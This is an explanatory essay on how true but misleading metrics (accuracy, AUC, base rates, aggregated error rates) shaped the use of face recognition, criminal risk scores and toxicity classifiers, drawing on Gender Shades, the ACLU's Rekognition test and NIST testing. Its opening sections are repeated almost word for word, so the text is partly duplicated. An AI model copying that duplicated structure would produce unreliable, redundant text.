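# How Misleading Safety Metrics Shaped the Deployment of Past Machine Learning Systems

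## How a good score can hide a failure

Machine learning systems are computer programs that derive their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write each one. Police forces, courts, websites and social media companies use them to sort people and posts. When an organisation adopts such a system, or has to explain why it still runs one, someone usually cites a figure, for example that the system is 99% accurate or makes no more mistakes with women than with men. A safety metric is a figure like this, offered as evidence that a system is accurate, fair or harmless enough to use. The figure can be correct even when the system fails many of the people it sorts.

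Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with stored photographs. In verification, such as at a passport gate, it checks the traveller against one picture. In identification, such as in a police search, it compares the face with a whole gallery and returns the closest candidates, each with a similarity score. A border guard, police officer or shop guard then decides whether to stop somebody. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) groups these products with programs that only detect a face or predict a trait such as gender or age.

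Criminal risk scores are based on a defendant's record and often an interview. COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, combines information on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency into a score from one to ten (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019, *Measurement and Fairness*). Judges and parole officials consult such scores when deciding on bail, sentence or release. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), more than a million defendants a year go through pretrial risk assessment in the United States.

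A toxicity classifier scores how likely a piece of text, typically an online comment, is to be abusive. A website's moderators may hide everything above a certain score, and AI developers use the same kind of score to filter training text or grade what a chatbot writes.

A toxicity classifier may be one part of a social media platform's automated content moderation system. The system takes in posts, images, videos and users' complaints, then deletes a post, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human reviewer. It often deletes a post without anyone looking at it first.

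### The four outcomes

Each of these systems gives a yes or no answer (match, high risk, toxic, against the rules). Either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A medical model is a convenient first example because the doctors later found out which patients were ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines the results for 894 women of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper counts a woman as high risk if the estimate is at least 10%.

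| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers among all cases | (414 + 296) / 894 | 79% |
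| False positive rate | flagged cases among the truly benign | 164 / 460 | 36% |
| False negative rate | missed cases among the truly malignant | 20 / 434 | 5% |
| Precision | truly malignant cases among the flagged | 414 / 578 | 72% |

This model raises eight false alarms for every cancer it misses, which its accuracy of 79% does not show. In this case the doctors wanted that imbalance. A threshold is the score at which a system's output changes from no to yes, and setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Neither setting is correct in itself. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice should depend on the harm each kind of error does, which no measure in the table takes into account.

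Because thresholds vary, developers like to quote the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require one. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and none would get the operation.

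A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since the women had 23% more cancers than its estimates implied. In arguments about fairness, calibration also means that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate whatever their group. This can conflict with equal error rates, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

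### Rare targets

About half of the women in the ADNEX data had cancer. The things that police forces and platforms look for are usually much rarer. The base rate, meaning how common the target is in the population examined, affects how likely an alert is to be correct.

A hypothetical camera system scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are on a watchlist. It misses 1% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it catches 99 people on the list and raises 999 false alerts. It classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, which makes it 99% accurate, but 91% of its 1,098 alerts are wrong. A camera that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

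A system's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones, here 99% over 1%, or 99. Multiplying the odds before the alert (1 to 999) by that ratio gives the odds that the alert is right, which are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

Pollanen applies this to courts. In most American jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag is right at least half the time only if the tool's likelihood ratio is at least 32. Pollanen puts existing tools between about 2 and 6, which gives a precision of 6% to 16%. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration would not help, because it doesn't change how defendants are ranked. Pollanen adds that many published evaluations use a more common outcome, such as any re-arrest, with a base rate of 20% to 30%.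 At a base rate of 25%, a likelihood ratio of 6 gives a precision of 67%, so a reader who assumes the same precision for violent felonies will greatly overestimate it.

A system with low precision can still be worth using. One correct alert in eleven might be good enough if an alert leads only to a second look at a photograph, but it is very weak grounds for holding someone in jail. Some researchers have called AUC misleading for rare outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, and I think they are right in their terms, because AUC measures ranking and does so whatever the base rate. A good AUC misleads when someone quotes it as though it settled whether to use the model.

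## How a good score can hide a failure

Machine learning systems are programs that derive their rules from examples. Police forces, courts, websites and social media companies use them to sort people and posts. When an organisation adopts such a system, or has to explain why it still uses one, someone usually offers a safety metric, a figure presented as evidence that the system is accurate, fair or harmless enough to use. The figure might show that the system is 99% accurate, or that it makes no more mistakes with women than with men. It can be correct even when the system fails many of the people it sorts.

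Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with stored photographs. At a passport gate, it checks the traveller against one picture (verification). In a police search, it compares the face with a whole gallery and returns the closest candidates, each with a similarity score (identification). A border guard, police officer or shop guard then decides whether to stop somebody. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) groups these products with programs that only detect a face or guess a trait such as gender or age.

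Criminal risk scores are based on a defendant's record and often an interview. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, combines information on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency into a score from one to ten. Judges and parole officials consult such scores when they decide on bail, sentence or release. More than a million defendants a year go through pretrial risk assessment in the United States, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026).

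A toxicity classifier scores a piece of text, typically an online comment, on how likely it is to be abusive. A website's moderators may hide comments that score above a threshold, and AI developers use the same kind of score to filter training text or grade a chatbot's writing.

A toxicity classifier may be one part of a social media platform's automated content moderation system. The system takes in posts, images, videos and users' complaints, then deletes a post, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human reviewer. It often deletes posts before a person has looked at them.

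### The four outcomes

Each of these systems can give a yes or a no (match, high risk, toxic, against the rules), and either answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A medical model is a convenient first example because the doctors later found out which patients were ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 894 women of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It classes a woman as high risk if that estimate was at least 10%.

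| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers among all cases | (414 + 296) / 894 | 79% |
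| False positive rate | flagged cases among the truly benign | 164 / 460 | 36% |
| False negative rate | missed cases among the truly malignant | 20 / 434 | 5% |
| Precision | truly malignant cases among the flagged | 414 / 578 | 72% |

An accuracy of 79% doesn't show that this model raises eight false alarms for every cancer it misses. The imbalance is deliberate and comes from the threshold, the score at which a system's output changes from no to yes. A threshold of 10% reflects a judgement that it is acceptable to perform up to nine unnecessary major operations for one necessary one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which none of the four measures reflects.

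Because thresholds vary, developers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, so none would get the major operation.

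A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the condition occurs, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to have it. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 23% more cancers than its estimates implied. In arguments about fairness, calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate whatever their group. This property can conflict with equal error rates, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

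### Rare targets

About half of the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, but the things that police forces and platforms look for are usually much rarer. The base rate, which is how common the target is in the population examined, affects how likely an alert is to be correct.

A hypothetical camera system scans 100,000 passers-by, 100 of whom are on a watchlist. It misses 1% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it catches 99 people on the list and raises 999 false alerts. The system is 99% accurate because it handles 99,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, but 91% of its 1,098 alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate, even though it would miss everyone on the watchlist.

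A system's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones, here 99% over 1%, or 99. In general, the odds that an alert is right equal the odds before the alert multiplied by this ratio. The odds before the alert are 1 to 999 here, so the odds that the alert is right are 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.

Pollanen applies this to courts. In most American jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag is right half the time only if the tool's likelihood ratio is at least 32. Pollanen puts existing tools between about 2 and 6, which gives a precision of 6% to 16%. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration would not help, because it would not change how the defendants are ranked. Pollanen adds that many published evaluations use a more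 common outcome, such as any re-arrest, with a base rate of 20% to 30%. At a base rate of 25%, a likelihood ratio of 6 gives a precision of 67%, so a reader who assumes the tool predicts violence equally well will greatly overestimate its precision for violent felonies.

How much precision a system needs depends on what its alerts lead to. One correct alert in eleven might be acceptable if an alert only prompts a second look at a photograph, but it is very weak grounds for holding someone in jail. Some researchers also call AUC misleading for rare outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because AUC measures ranking whatever the base rate. They object to treating good ranking and calibration as enough to decide whether to use a model.

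### How a true number misleads

The best-known way a good score can hide a failure is by averaging over groups. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test set with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports errors separately for each group or condition.

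The groups that matter may not have names, though. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 710 models to spot toxic comments and tested them on comments with a different mix of references to gender, religion and race. Over the whole test set, models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data. But among the 52,823 test comments, the researchers found 25,000 on which models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse. They used an algorithm designed to find such a subset, so the result shows how much an average can conceal more than how often it does. Still, neither random subsets nor the hardest examples produced the same reversal.

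Results broken down by group can also be misleading. In police face recognition, two groups can have the same accuracy but different errors, as Alsayed (2026) points out in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement*. One group may bear most of the false matches, and so most of the wrongful suspicion, while the other has more missed matches. Nagpal, Madras and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the validity of disaggregated evaluations for algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities.

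A flattering denominator needs no averaging. The invented camera's 999 false alerts are 1% of the innocent passers-by and 91% of the alerts, and a vendor may truthfully print whichever figure it prefers. Or suppose a platform removes 1,000 hateful posts, 950 of which its software found before anyone complained, while another 19,000 stay up. "We found 95% ourselves" is true of the posts it removed. (Platforms call this the proactive rate; prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, is a different figure.)

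The choice of test data can also hide a failure. A system may recognise 99% of faces in well-lit passport portraits but only 60% of faces from a ceiling camera at dusk, and a test that uses only portraits would miss the difference. Barocas and colleagues point to a subtler omission, where a test of face identification uses only images in which software has already detected a face and so leaves out all the people whose faces it cannot detect. They also note that a laboratory test omits the guard or officer who acts on the result.

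A system may be used at a different threshold from the one at which it was tested. Suppose a vendor's brochure reports one false match in 10,000 comparisons at a similarity threshold of 0.9. If a police force lowers the threshold to 0.7 to get more leads, the rate might rise to one in 100, even though the brochure's figure is still correct for 0.9.

A deeper problem is what the test counts as the truth. Developers seldom observe crime or harm directly, so they rely on a record that stands in for it, such as an arrest, a user's report or a rater's label. If two neighbourhoods have equal drug dealing but one has twice the patrols and twice the arrests, a score that predicts arrests perfectly will rate that neighbourhood's residents as twice the risk and still look highly accurate. Such a score lacks construct validity, which means that it does not capture what it is said to measure. Jacobs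 and Wallach, who brought the idea from the social sciences into debates on algorithmic fairness, note that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest.

Construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to, is a matter of degree. Researchers can test it by asking whether the measure covers the whole concept, agrees with other validated measures, or also picks up something else. The last question exposed the problem with a health care model that used patients' future costs to stand for their needs. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the model picked for extra help were Black. Measures can also agree because they share a flaw, as COMPAS scores probably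 would with those of other tools that count arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' output.

Uneven policing can also distort the inputs. Pollanen shows in a simplified model that if people in one group are arrested and charged more often without being more violent, the highest precision any count of such markers can reach is lower for that group. The gap is sixfold with the paper's illustrative values.

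### Numbers that people manage

A metric may be sound at first and lose its meaning once people's jobs depend on it. If an employer rates moderators on the share of complaints they close within a day, they will learn to close the difficult ones without reading them, and the share will rise.

In the mid-1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about the evaluation of American social programmes. He argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Under pressure to raise it, some forces left complaints unrecorded, and some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to break-ins they had probably not committed. Campbell limited his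 claim to the United States, at least at first, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In an account republished as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s targeted whichever measure of the money supply had followed national income most closely, and that the relationship then broke down worst for the measure they had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked as a humorous aside that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example that sales of wedding rings may predict births, but a government that restricted ring sales would not reduce births. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",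 is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that wider use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably stated the idea first.

Campbell's law usually fits safety metrics better, because it concerns people who have a reason to improve the figure and covers damage to the work as well as to the number. Neither law proves anything about a particular case. If a toxicity rate falls after managers make it a target, the product may have improved, and checking whether it did requires a second, independent measure.

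### What counts as misleading

None of these examples requires a lie. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which handles complaints about the public use of statistics, has also had to deal with accurate statements that mislead. In *A new definition*, it says it is concerned when people use statistics to convey "a descriptive statement that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support", although the statement is otherwise accurate. The OSR considered making the speaker's intention part of the test but decided against it, because intentions are hard to establish and arguing over them causes needless controversy. Its example is interest rates that fell from March to April but stayed above their level at the start of the year. "Rates fell from March to April" is correct, "rates are falling" could mislead, and "rates are at an all-time low" is false.

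The same distinctions apply to the invented camera. It is true that the system handles 99% of passers-by correctly, misleading to tell officers on that basis that they can trust its alerts, and false that it never errs. A safety metric is therefore misleading when the figure is accurate but the wider evidence does not support the claim people base on it. Every metric leaves something out, so an omission alone does not make one misleading. People must also base a claim on the metric, and there must be evidence against that claim. If that evidence turns up only years later, the metric still misled people all along, though whether anyone should have known better is a separate question.

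### Whether the number shaped the decision

Almost every software purchase comes with favourable figures because vendors publish them, so the existence of a good figure when a city bought its cameras is little evidence that it influenced the purchase. The figure shaped the decision only if the city would have chosen differently with a worse one, and other reasons, such as price, a political promise or an existing contract, may have been enough.

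The best evidence that a figure influenced a decision is a rule set in advance, such as a tender that excludes any product with a false match rate above a stated limit, or a decision that changed when the figure did. Next best is a document from before the decision that gives the figure as a reason, such as a council paper, a judgment or an internal memo. Sworn or detailed testimony from participants can be similarly useful, allowing for faulty memory and self-interest. A press release from the week after the launch is weak evidence of why a council bought a system. It may be good evidence of why the council kept it, since a figure that played no part in the purchase can still persuade a council to keep a system when residents complain.

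A metric's influence on adoption and its influence on daily use also need separate evidence. A police chief may buy a system because of its published accuracy, while the officer making an arrest has never seen that figure and relies on the similarity score on the screen. A judge may see a risk score and disregard it. Purchase records can show what persuaded the buyer, but only records of individual cases can show how the system affected the people it was used on.

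## Researchers' tests of commercial face analysis

In the mid-2010s, developers of face recognition software usually cited its score on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of celebrity photographs for testing verification (whether two pictures show the same person). In 2014 a team at Facebook reported an accuracy of 97.35% and described this as close to human performance. But *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5% of the people in LFW are male and 83.5% are white, and notes that the Facebook team did not break its result down by race or gender.

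If race and gender were unrelated in LFW, about 4% of the faces would belong to women who are not white. Software could get a third of those faces wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. Facebook's software could have done so and still scored 97.35%, but the score is not evidence that it did.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked two newer benchmarks by labelling one picture of each person. Adience, from 2014, tests software that estimates gender and age. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse, and its makers picked the pictures without a face detector so that a detector's failures wouldn't shape the collection. Even so, fewer than one in twenty of the people in it were darker-skinned women. The last row of the table shows the test set that Buolamwini and Gebru later built.

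| Benchmark | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research. Microsoft was one of the companies they tested. They built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have a high share of women and because average skin colour differs sharply between the three African and three Nordic countries. Members of parliament are also public figures, and governments publish their portraits under permissive licences.

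The researchers labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types and judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including both authors, rated the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a rating that was off by one type would usually not change a person's group. The annotators labelled each person male or female from name, title and appearance, because those were the only two labels the products could return.

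In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Each company sold its classifier as part of an API, an online service that other firms build into their own products.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Error, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
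| Error, darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Error, lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Error, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Reporting error rates by gender alone or skin color alone would have understated this disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, a little over half its rate for darker-skinned women.

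The overall accuracy also depends heavily on who is in the test set. With the same error rates for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, the products would have scored about 97.8%, 96.7% and 94.9%.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and the African ones varied more in pose. They looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and showed people of both skin groups. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other mistakes. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%. The subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them means little, but it has about 150 darker-skinned women, and blurry photos don't plausibly explain error rates that high.

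"Gender Shades" does not claim that skin colour itself was the cause. Darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training images. Barocas and colleagues class most well-known tests of this kind as exploratory, because a conclusive test would have to account for every other factor that affects performance.

None of the three companies had published results on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru showed what an overall accuracy of around 90% would have hidden if a vendor had quoted it, but they did not catch any vendor quoting a misleading number for gender classification. They also showed that customers had been buying these products without any breakdown to consult.

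### The retest, and Amazon's objection

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, and the press named the companies in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported running the same portraits through the products again in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after getting the results and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190 days. The retest also included Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American firm, neither of which had been in the first study.

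| | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Nobody had tested these two companies in 2017, so they may also have improved, and the retest therefore doesn't show that companies improve only when researchers name them. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence of its influence. The retest also further weakens the argument about poor photographs, because the new versions did better on the same portraits. Some of the gain might be specific to those portraits, though. The researchers had not released the benchmark, but their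 paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it from parliamentary websites.

IBM reported that the new version of its software had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on IBM's own replica of the benchmark, compared with 17.0% in the retest. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, which removes the faces that were hardest for its software to classify. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, although they too left out faces that a product failed to detect.

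Amazon rejected the retest. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, wrote in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, the company's face analysis service, and had not given a confidence threshold. Amazon's own test of the latest version, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender.

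Wood's main objection was that classifying gender is different from identifying a person. Rekognition has one function that describes a face (gender, smile, glasses), mostly so that customers can search photo collections, and another that matches faces. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and different training data. When Amazon used the matching function to compare parliamentary portraits with a million other faces, it got no false matches at a threshold of 99%.

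Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels is not a rate of false matches, and nobody should quote it as one. Errors in gender labels are still a reason to test matching for similar gaps, which US government researchers found in 2019. Amazon's own result doesn't settle the matter, because the post gives no figure for the true matches that Rekognition missed at such a strict threshold.

### Members of Congress and the mugshots

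The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had already tested the matching function the previous summer. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how staff loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the face of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's arrest photograph.

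That is 5.2% of the people searched for, and only about two false matches per million comparisons, because each search compares one face with 25,000 others. Both figures are correct, but the first is closer to what would matter to someone whose face the police search for. Neither figure measures the precision of a police search, because the members were presumably not in the gallery, so every match was bound to be wrong, whereas some police suspects will be in it.

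Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. About 10% of the members of colour were falsely matched, compared with about 4% of the others. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in one or two tests out of a hundred, so it is probably not due to chance. The gallery may be part of the reason. If it held a disproportionate number of Black people, a Black legislator's face had more chances of resembling one of them.

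Amazon's answer was about the threshold, the minimum confidence score that Rekognition customers set. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) called the default of 80% suitable for many general uses but wrong for public safety. Wood said police should use 99% and, even then, treat a match as one input among several.

Amazon had not been consistent about the threshold. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), records that on the same day, an Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the guidance for police was 95% or higher. A year earlier, Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had written a guide to finding people in arrest photographs. The guide set the threshold at 85%, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding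 to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

The sheriff's office was also the only known police customer of Rekognition at the time. When Gizmodo asked whether the office followed the 99% guideline, a spokesperson said it neither set nor used a threshold. Deputies got five possible matches for every search, however low the scores, and the Daily Herald reported that the screen did not show the scores. At least four of the five matches were therefore wrong every time, unless the gallery held several pictures of the same person.

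A detective can still use a list like that as a source of leads, and Amazon defended it on those grounds. POGO quotes Wood's reply on Twitter that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven". But only days earlier, Wood had written that police looking for a person of interest should use both the 99% threshold and human judgement. Amazon's later policy guidelines returned to 99%.

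The ACLU's 28 false matches are good evidence of what a customer gets without changing the settings, but poor evidence of how often police would act on a false match, because no officer checked the results. Amazon's 99% is a recommended minimum confidence score. The score ranks possible matches within one system, so 99% does not mean that 99 out of 100 such matches are right. Amazon's later test on parliamentary portraits suggests that a search at that setting might well have avoided most or all of the 28 false matches. But Congress would have learned little from that result about Washington County, where there was no minimum score. The sheriff's actual settings were more useful than either number for judging the police use that people were arguing about.

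The ACLU's objections went beyond accuracy. Snow, an ACLU lawyer, replied to Amazon in ACLU comments that a different threshold would not remove the danger and might make it worse. The ACLU feared that police would track protesters and immigration officers would monitor immigrants, and more reliable matching would help them do both.

### Improvement on the tested task

By October 2019, Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers were close to perfect on a new set of faces. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested both companies' products on five tasks, along with a product from Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

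| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Age, within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The gender row supports Amazon's statement that its newer version had improved. The results also fit the researchers' suspicion that companies fix only the task that outsiders have tested, since Clarifai's gender gap was similar to those of 2017 and Microsoft and Amazon had very large gaps on age. All three products performed worst on age for darker-skinned women.

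The age result is weaker than it looks because the lighter-skinned women in the photographs were 32 on average and the darker-skinned men 41, and the researchers concede that they cannot tell how much age itself explains the differences. They also had no earlier figures for the age task, so the gap may have shrunk since 2017 without closing. On smiles, Microsoft and Amazon did worst with lighter-skinned men. The safest reading is that a good result on one task is very weak evidence of performance on another, even within the same product. This also applies to Wood's objection, since Rekognition's gender classification results cannot show whether it is good or bad at matching, even after the classifier is repaired.

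An audit also measures only the groups that the auditors chose. Raji and colleagues mention a face check that locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, a failure that comparing men with women would not reveal. They doubt that gender classification was worth fixing, since it can promote stereotypes even when it is right and has no correct answer for people who are neither male nor female.

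Several bills in the United States would have made audits like Gender Shades a condition for approving face recognition products. Raji and colleagues oppose this because they think a bad result is a reason to delay or stop a product, but a good result cannot justify using one. A company can see which groups and tasks the auditors picked, and it may train on the test pictures if they come from a public source, as the celebrity photographs did.

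### Repairs and withdrawals

The companies first responded by repairing their products. Statements by IBM, Microsoft and Kairos suggest that they mainly added more varied training pictures, but outsiders don't know what the new training sets contained or what else changed. In the search for such pictures, IBM assembled a research collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. Neither the people who had uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to this use.

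Some companies also made their products harder to test. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the retest, and in September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public API. These changes kept some developers from building on a flawed product, but they also made testing slower and more expensive for outsiders, even though business customers may still have been using the software.

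In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market entirely. Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law to regulate it, and Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. The audits had added to the pressure on the companies, since Amazon shareholders, civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had all cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and federal agencies. But the companies acted more than two years after the first results and within weeks of the start of the protests, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

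Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the features of its face service that infer gender, age and emotional state, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Its product had scored 99.94% on gender classification in the celebrity test.

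## Government laboratory tests of face recognition

Gender Shades measured how well commercial products label gender, and Amazon objected that recognising a person is a different task. Government laboratories have tested recognition directly, using collections of visa and arrest photographs that few outside researchers could obtain.

### How a laboratory tests a search

A police search starts with a probe, which is a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The operator can limit how many candidates the software returns from the database and set a threshold for their similarity scores.

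The laboratory runs two kinds of search. In a mated search, the person in the probe also has a photograph in the database. The true positive identification rate is the share of mated searches that return that photograph. In a non-mated search, the person isn't in the database, so any candidate is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. With no threshold, even accurate software always returns a candidate, so this rate is 100%.

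The rate also rises with the size of the database. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *p* of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* photographs produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, this probability is about 16% for 180,000 photographs and practically 100% for 19 million.

Neither rate gives the precision of a police search, because precision also depends on how many of the people police look for are in the database, which nobody knows in advance.

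### NIST's demographic results

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tests developers' software on photographs the developers never see. This removes one weakness of public audits, because companies cannot train on the test photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, published in December 2019 by NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American arrest records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

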